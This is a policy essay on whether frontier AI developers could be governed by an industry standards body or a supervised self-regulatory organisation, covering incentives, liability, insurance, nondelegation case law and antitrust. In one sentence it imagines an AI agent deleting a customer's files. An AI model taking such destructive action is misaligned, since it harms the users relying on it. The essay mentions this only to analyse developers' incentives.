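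*Coming Clean…and Cleaning Up?*, a study of a national programme that encouraged companies to report their own violations, found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of participating facilities, especially those with good records. This is a sensible way to use limited inspectors, but it could weaken self-regulation over time if the scrutiny was part of the reason companies behaved well.

For AI, these findings support routine government testing of every frontier developer rather than reliance on reputation. They also suggest that a standards body would have the least effect on the careless companies that most need it. SAFA's founders had the best scores on the White House commitments, so their good behaviour under SAFA would be weak evidence of how it would work for other companies.

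### Which industry frontier AI resembles

Frontier AI developers have some of the nuclear industry's incentives, but mostly for accidents that would also hurt them. If an agent deletes a customer's files, its developer may lose the customer. Some loss-of-control incidents would damage the developer directly. The Hugging Face break-in also reached OpenAI's own systems, which gave the company its own reason to isolate its models better. The harm from a model that helps a stranger write malicious software or grow a virus is more like a chemical plant's pollution, because nearly all of it falls on others.

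Damage may also be hard to trace to a particular company. Everyone knew which reactor had melted down in 1979, but hackers don't usually say which model they used, and a near miss inside a company may never become public. King and Lenox could study chemical pollution only because the law required factories to report it, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. The incident reports required by California and New York are useful, but they cover only serious incidents, not the smaller failures that would show whether a company was becoming more careful.

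Even good data might not show whether an AI standards body was working. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that had not joined. If all five or so frontier developers joined a body at once, as the nuclear utilities did, there would be no non-members to compare them with.

The nuclear industry's strongest incentive to police itself was the fear that one accident would shut down every company. Frontier developers may have less to fear. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with finance, where the belief that the economy can't do without banks protected the industry after the 2008 crisis. Many businesses already depend on AI, and a president worried about China would hesitate to shut down every American developer over one company's mistake. The Hugging Face break-in in July didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a new model in November.

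On the other hand, the public is already uneasy about AI, and officials have shown that they can act suddenly. The restrictions that began with Anthropic in June soon led to pressure on OpenAI too. A shutdown wouldn't have to be very likely to influence the companies, because they have so much to lose. Suppose it would cost frontier developers $200 billion together. In the worked example, an 8 percent chance that an accident would lead to a shutdown adds $16 billion to the industry's expected loss from an accident, which is enough to make the safeguard worthwhile.

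Developers would still have to act on that shared interest, and competition makes this harder for them than it was for the utilities. A utility rarely lost business by helping a plant in another state run more safely, but an AI company that delays a model to protect the industry's reputation gives its rivals a chance to win its customers. The shutdown could also still come from an accident at a company outside the body, such as Meta, over which SAFA would have none of the authority that the NRC had over every reactor.

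For most harms to outsiders, frontier AI therefore looks more like the chemical industry than like nuclear power. The companies' record on the White House commitments supports this comparison, since it was best where keeping a promise also helped sales. For a disaster that everyone could trace to a frontier model, the industry might behave more like nuclear power, but only if developers expected to share the consequences. A supervised SRO backed by a capable government agency would be closer to INPO's situation than SAFA would.

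### What liability and insurance can do

Liability would make developers pay for some of the harm they cause, and it could persuade them to buy safeguards even if many claims failed. In the worked example, a developer acting alone would buy the safeguard if it expected to pay about a fifth of outsiders' losses. If victims recovered everything in half of all cases and nothing in the rest, the expected payment would be $48 billion, which is more than enough. If they succeeded in only one case in ten, it would be $9.6 billion, which is too little. Victims might well succeed that rarely if they couldn't show which model an attacker had used.

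A developer also can't pay more than it has. Suppose it has $10 billion in assets and a court orders it to pay for all $96 billion of the damage. It goes bankrupt and loses $10 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $100 million on average, half of what the safeguard costs. Raising its legal liability further would make no difference. Google and Microsoft could pay a very large award, so liability should influence them more than a start-up with an equally dangerous model. But a large company might try to limit its liability by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

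The law could require developers to carry insurance. Suppose a developer must insure itself for $20 billion, and the safeguard cuts the chance of an accident from 3 percent to 2 percent. An insurer that charged the expected cost would lower the premium from $600 million to $400 million, which would pay for the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen, because otherwise it would charge the same premium with or without the safeguard. Car insurers have millions of past accidents to learn from, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

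Developers could instead insure one another, as nuclear operators partly do. Five developers sharing a $16 billion loss equally would pay $3.2 billion each, so each would have a reason to inspect the other four. But the company at fault would also pay less than if it bore the loss alone, so the pool would need the power to charge careless members more or expel them. Expulsion would matter only if the law required developers to have insurance.

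Even $16 billion would cover only a sixth of outsiders' losses in the example, and it couldn't compensate people who had died. For harms this large, a government could require the safeguard directly, whatever the developer's assets, but it would still have to make compliance cheaper than cheating. Skipping the safeguard saves the developer $190 million after subtracting its own expected losses. If inspectors caught the developer half the time, the fine would have to exceed $380 million. California's S.B. 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation.

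## What powers the body would need and whether it could lawfully hold them

If a developer refused to pay a $380 million fine, a private standards body could collect it only if a contract or a law obliged the developer to pay. FINRA can exclude a firm from the securities business for not paying, but frontier developers generally don't need anyone's permission to sell a model in the United States.

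The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, attributes the Food and Drug Administration's strength to the rule that companies can't market a drug without its approval. The institute describes the equivalent controls on AI as "haphazard". For example, cloud services that hold federal data need certification from a federal programme called FedRAMP, but the rest of the AI industry doesn't.

### Penalties without a statute

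SAFA could write penalties into a contract with each member. For example, each founding member could put $100 million into an account and agree to forfeit it if an independent panel found that the member had skipped a required test. This would be more convincing than a promise, but American courts often refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment rather than a fair estimate of the damage. A member could also resign before training its next model.

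The government could help today by buying only certified models, as Thomas suggests. *Governing AI Without Agencies* also recommends using federal purchasing to support self-regulation. If a developer earned $1 billion of its $30 billion in revenue from federal contracts, losing them all would cost it about 3 percent of its revenue, while a developer with no federal contracts would lose nothing.

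A statute could forbid developers to offer a frontier model unless they belonged to the body. Expulsion would then be as serious for a developer as for a broker, but that might make the body reluctant to expel anyone.

### The trouble with having five members

FINRA has so many members that it can usually expel one without losing much of its fee income. If five AI developers funded a body equally, expelling one would cost the body a fifth of its income. Thomas's levy on computing providers would largely solve that problem, but expulsion would still hurt every hospital, bank and government office that used the developer's models.

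Auditing shows how a large firm can escape the harshest punishment. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over Enron, leaving four large audit firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial. The attorney general explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. A president would have similar reasons to spare one of five leading AI developers, as well as the fear that punishing it would help China.

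Fines are easier to impose but would have to be much larger than FINRA's. The $26 million that FINRA fined Robinhood in 2025 would be less than eight hours' revenue for a developer with $30 billion in annual sales. A fine of 3 percent of those sales would be $900 million.

A delay might be the most credible serious penalty. If the developer expected a new model to add 10 percent to its sales, holding the model back for a month would cost it about $250 million, while customers could keep using the old one. The body could also require extra testing or switch off one dangerous capability. Fixing the penalties for common violations in advance would help, because the other four members would be competing with the accused company. They might want to hurt it, or go easy on it in case they were next. An independent panel should therefore decide the case.

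### Foreign, open-weight and internal models

Thomas's plan would keep foreign developers out of the SRO and regulate their models through American cloud companies and resellers, which US courts can easily reach. It would exclude them partly because foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests. In the long run, Thomas and Google would like each country to test its own developers' models and accept other countries' approvals, though the United States and China seem unlikely to trust each other's tests soon.

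The Commerce Department can already restrict some foreign technology. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, under rules on technology linked to foreign adversaries. It might be able to restrict a Chinese model in the same way, but those rules address threats from particular countries and don't provide a general safety test.

The government would pay for the tests for Thomas's register of open-weight models, and anyone who wanted a failed model listed could propose a fix and pay for another test. The register would not affect copies that criminals had already downloaded.

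Stopping an American developer from publishing a model's weights would also raise a free-speech question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are long lists of numbers that people can't read the way they read code, so courts might treat them differently.

A rule triggered by a model's release would not cover models used only inside a company, so those models need a different legal trigger. Thomas's membership rule would cover any company "maintaining" a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it sold the model, and would require internal models to pass safety tests too. The rule would not cover a developer that built an equally capable model with less computing power. Thomas would let officials add companies that were plainly structured to evade the rule, but that power might not extend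 to a developer that fell below the threshold because its training was efficient.

To enforce a rule on internal models, inspectors would need to see computers and records that a company would rather keep private. SAFA could get this access only with the company's consent. Congress could require companies to grant access, but giving a private body the power to search and punish them raises constitutional problems.

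### The coal cases

The private nondelegation doctrine holds that a private body may use government power only under the control of a government agency. It comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases about coal.

A 1935 law let the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry, including producers who disagreed. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it let some businesses govern others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

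Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers functioned "subordinately" to the commission.

If Congress let five developers vote on a testing rule that bound everyone else, it would repeat the mistake of the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935, which the Supreme Court struck down. The arrangement would look more like the Bituminous Coal Act of 1937, which the Court upheld, if the developers could only propose the rule and the Commerce Department could rewrite it.

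Courts rarely used the doctrine for decades afterwards. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), said the doctrine could aptly be called "dead to both academia and the courts" before the recent challenge to FINRA. The Supreme Court reaffirmed the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) but upheld the arrangement at issue, in which a private company calculated figures that the Federal Communications Commission used to set telephone companies' contributions to a fund. The commission appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures before they took effect.

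### Horse racing

An AI body would do much more than arithmetic, so the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a closer comparison. In 2020 Congress gave this private body the power to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's policy.

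The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2022 that this was unconstitutional. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, copying the power the SEC has over FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making arrangement have accepted it, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

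The courts disagree about whether the authority and its contractor can lawfully hold their enforcement powers, which are to investigate people, demand records, search stables, impose fines and go to court. In one case, private investigators searched a trailer and found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a vet had forgotten to remove. The vet received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban.

On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that these enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote that this comes too late, because the private body has by then investigated, searched, charged and fined someone without the agency's approval. People who settle may never reach the FTC. Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that let car enthusiasts stop speeding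 drivers and write tickets. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law, even if the police reviewed the fines later.

The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana had brought that case, Courthouse News reported. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton found that the authority "lacks the final say" over rule-making and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The court reasoned that the FTC could use its rule-making power to control the authority's searches or require it to get approval before suing. Duncan replied that an agency can't rewrite a division of powers that Congress put in the statute.

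The Eighth Circuit also upheld the law in 2024, but the Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the court to reconsider. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by July 2026. The Fifth Circuit has paused its own ruling, so the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority has kept working in most of that court's territory. The docket for the Supreme Court's *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that the losing states in the Sixth Circuit case asked for review on 15 May. The authority responded on 28 August and filed its *Certificate of Compliance* (2026) with the response.

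The most useful part of the Fifth Circuit's ruling for AI may be its comparison of the horse-racing authority with FINRA. The SEC can investigate and enforce FINRA's rules itself, withdraw FINRA's power to enforce them, and remove its board members for cause. Only the SEC, not FINRA, can sue in federal court. The FTC has none of these powers over the horse-racing authority. The judges did not say whether FINRA is constitutional, but Congress could reduce the constitutional risk for an AI body by giving its supervisor all the powers the SEC has.

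### Alpine Securities and later challenges to FINRA

It may be unlawful even for FINRA to expel a member before the SEC can review the decision. FINRA tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, with the expulsion taking effect before SEC review. On 22 November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that this probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025)). The court let FINRA continue its case but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

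The ruling was preliminary and narrow. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the whole proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025, and on the same day FINRA moved to propose a rule requiring SEC review before any expulsion takes effect, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. Alpine's wider claims went back to the trial court and were still pending in April 2026.

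An AI body that blocked a model would raise the same problem as FINRA's fast expulsion, because the developer would lose sales before any government official reviewed the case. Congress could require the supervisor to confirm a block within a few days, while the model stayed off the market. A short pause seems easier to defend than an open-ended ban, but *Alpine* doesn't settle whether a private body could impose even a short pause.

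Other objections to FINRA concern the right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for fraud. Because of that ruling, the judges in Eric Smith's case thought he might have been entitled to a jury. *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* (Ryan, 2026) raises jury-trial concerns about FINRA, the audit oversight board and the horse-racing authority.

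AI safety penalties might be less vulnerable to a demand for a jury trial. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, and a rule requiring developers to test for biological risks is more like a workplace safety rule than a ban on fraud. If the body accused a developer of lying about its test results, though, the developer would have a stronger claim to a jury.

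Compulsory membership creates another difficulty. In Smith's case, Judge Eric Murphy pointed out that brokers once joined exchanges voluntarily and so could be said to have accepted the exchanges' private hearings. Since 1983 they have had no such choice. Murphy questioned whether the government can make people give up constitutional rights as a condition of working in an industry, but did not settle the question. In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer similarly called compulsory participation "the constitutional hinge" for an AI body.

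A lawsuit filed in Delaware on 1 April 2026 raises most of these objections. Two brokerages, Boustead Securities and Sutter Securities, say that FINRA's accusations harmed them before any hearing. They allege that FINRA told Nasdaq not to approve share offerings that Boustead was handling, and that the firm processing Sutter's trades dropped it after the charges became public. A public accusation that a model was unsafe could also drive away a developer's customers within days, so an AI body would need to decide carefully when to publish one.

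### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made it harder to keep any supervisor independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Congress can't stop the president from removing FTC commissioners at will, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's distinct history.

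The ruling directly concerned only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. This would weaken one argument for making the SEC the supervisor, since the SEC would no longer be much more independent than the Commerce Department.

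Congress can still make interference harder. It could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present for a decision, or more than a simple majority to approve one. If a five-member commission needed four votes to overturn a safety finding, a president whose party held three seats would need at least one vote from outside the party. But the same rule could stop the commission from acting in an emergency, and it wouldn't work for a supervising agency led by one person.

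*Slaughter* strengthens Thomas's argument that a private board could protect safety decisions from politics, but makes such a board harder to defend in court. The Court said that an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, and that the president must control such power. An SRO that fined developers would be doing much the same thing. To defeat a nondelegation challenge, its lawyers would have to show that it was subordinate to officials who answer to the president, but Thomas hopes the board will limit that control.

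### Does supervisor approval solve the problem?

Thomas answers the nondelegation problem by letting the supervisor approve or replace the SRO's rules. The supervisor could also enforce the rules directly, because Thomas accepts that giving the SRO sole power to enforce them would be legally risky.

This answer is strong for rule-making, given how the courts have treated the amended horse-racing law, but less secure for enforcement. Thomas wants only the board to have the power to remove its members, a feature the Fifth Circuit counted against the horse-racing authority. Congress could fix this by letting the supervisor remove a member for serious misconduct, as the SEC can at FINRA, though a president might abuse the power.

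Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation objects that supervisor approval would not be enough. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed as the Constitution requires, usually by the president with the Senate's consent. FINRA's staff are not appointed this way. The foundation has made the same argument against FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

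Courts have not yet accepted this argument. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim against the horse-racing authority because the authority is a private body whose directors the government does not appoint. Judge Walker took the claim more seriously when Alpine raised it against FINRA's hearing officers, but the appeals court did not decide it. A challenger can therefore argue that the AI body has too much government power if it is private, or that its officials need proper appointments if it is really part of the government.

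Letting the government appoint the board would answer Morgan's objection, but it would make the board look more like part of the government, and after *Slaughter* the president might be able to dismiss its members. Congress could name the first independent governors, as Thomas suggests, only if courts treated the body as private, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress can't appoint people who enforce federal law.

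Kevin Frazier's *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (2026) says there is a "serious argument" for giving private experts a large role, but that its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog. Frazier also wrote the Cato Institute's plan for several specialised evaluators, under which an agency would make or review any decision to block a release, impose a penalty or demand a company's information, because a private body that used such powers with too little government control could be unlawful.

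That approach seems the safest under the current rulings. Government review would slow the body down, as Frazier warns, but perhaps not by much. FINRA expelled only one firm in 2025. An AI supervisor might have to review a few blocked releases a year, and it could do so quickly if it had its own engineers. Thomas already leaves suspensions and large fines to the supervisor, so Thomas and Frazier are closer on penalties than their titles suggest. They disagree more about whether one private body should do the rest.

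### Why agreeing to slow down could be illegal

A body without government power avoids most of these constitutional problems but is constrained by antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies as the main legal limit on self-regulation. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can lawfully decide by itself to hold back a model for a month, but it may break the law if it agrees with its rivals to do so, because customers lose the benefit of companies competing to release sooner.

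Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Companies can also use a shared timetable to avoid spending money on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American car makers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, in part by coordinating when they would install it. They settled the case that year. An agreement among AI companies to delay dangerous models would be meant to improve safety, but a court would have to decide whether it actually did.

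Some forms of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a common technical standard against its harm to competition. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on how to test for cyberattacks and each then chose its own release date, they would still be competing. Sharing details of a new jailbreak would also be fairly easy to defend, as long as the companies didn't discuss prices or launch plans.

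Punishing outsiders would be riskier. In the 1930s a group of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The group inspected its members' books and fined those who broke its rules. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order against the boycott and called the guild "an extra-governmental agency". If SAFA persuaded cloud companies to refuse service to Meta or a Chinese developer, it could face the same objection.

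### What protection standards bodies have

The *Hydrolevel* case established that standards bodies can be liable for what their volunteers do. Under a 2004 law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, courts must consider the benefits of a body's standards work, and a body that has notified the government of that work pays only the plaintiff's actual losses instead of the usual triple damages.

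To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. SAFA might not qualify if its three founders controlled it. The limit on damages generally doesn't cover competing companies that take part and stand to benefit, so Google could still face triple damages even if SAFA did not.

Government supervision can provide stronger protection against antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas broker without explaining why. The Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's action. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. An AI statute could avoid years of argument by stating which joint decisions are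 exempt from antitrust law.

### The subscribers' lawsuit and Amodei's waiver

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The subscribers cite the companies' public support for slowing AI as evidence of an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

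The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that companies may campaign together for a law even if it would reduce competition, so asking Congress for a slowdown is generally lawful. Similar public statements don't prove an agreement by themselves, because rivals can reach the same view independently. The case would be much stronger if private messages showed the companies agreeing on release dates. The lawsuit may discourage even lawful safety talks, because company lawyers would worry how they would look to a jury.

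Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks between AI developers, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, because developers can share jailbreaks and write tests now, but a joint promise to stop training larger models would be hard to defend without an exemption.

In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, most of the antitrust experts who were asked opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies about ordinary safety work, and the Justice Department already lets businesses ask how it would view a planned agreement. But its answer doesn't stop customers from suing, so guidance would give little protection to companies that coordinated a slowdown.

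A useful antitrust exemption would protect companies from both government prosecution and private lawsuits. It could cover agreements on testing and on how long to delay a model that failed, but not agreements on prices, wages or how to divide customers. Officials could attend the meetings and keep records. Those conditions would address much of Gomez's fear of a cartel, though the largest developers could still use a delay to protect their lead.

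### The Defense Production Act

The president could offer some antitrust protection without a new law. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to deal with a threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't achieve the same purpose. Companies then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement, unless their purpose was to break those laws.

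The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up an agreement that let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies. An AI agreement could take as long unless officials prepared it in advance.

Thomas would have the resulting group write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval. Testing for cyberattack and biological weapons risks fits the law's defence purpose well, but a general programme covering fraud or job losses probably wouldn't. The agreement also couldn't force anyone to join, and a later president could end it.

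### What each body could do today

SAFA could start most of its technical work now, and the government could sponsor a voluntary forerunner of an SRO. Only Congress could make the rules of either body binding on the whole industry.

| Power | Industry-only body | Supervised SRO | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write standards and test models that developers submit | Today | Today, as a voluntary forerunner | Today, through CAISI |
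| Fine a developer for breaking a safety rule | Today, if the developer has agreed by contract | Needs Congress, with large fines safest in the supervisor's hands | Needs Congress |
| Inspect models used only inside a company | Today, with consent | Compulsory access needs Congress | Compulsory access needs Congress |
| Block an unsafe model | No power over a developer that refuses | Needs Congress, and probably prompt government review | A general power needs Congress, though export controls already allow some restrictions |
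| Keep untested foreign or open-weight models off American cloud services | No, and organising a boycott could be illegal | Needs Congress | A general rule needs Congress, though officials can already restrict some foreign technology |
| Coordinate a slowdown among rivals | Legally risky without an exemption | Possible today under a Defense Production Act agreement, but only among volunteers | Could sponsor that agreement today, but needs Congress to order a slowdown |
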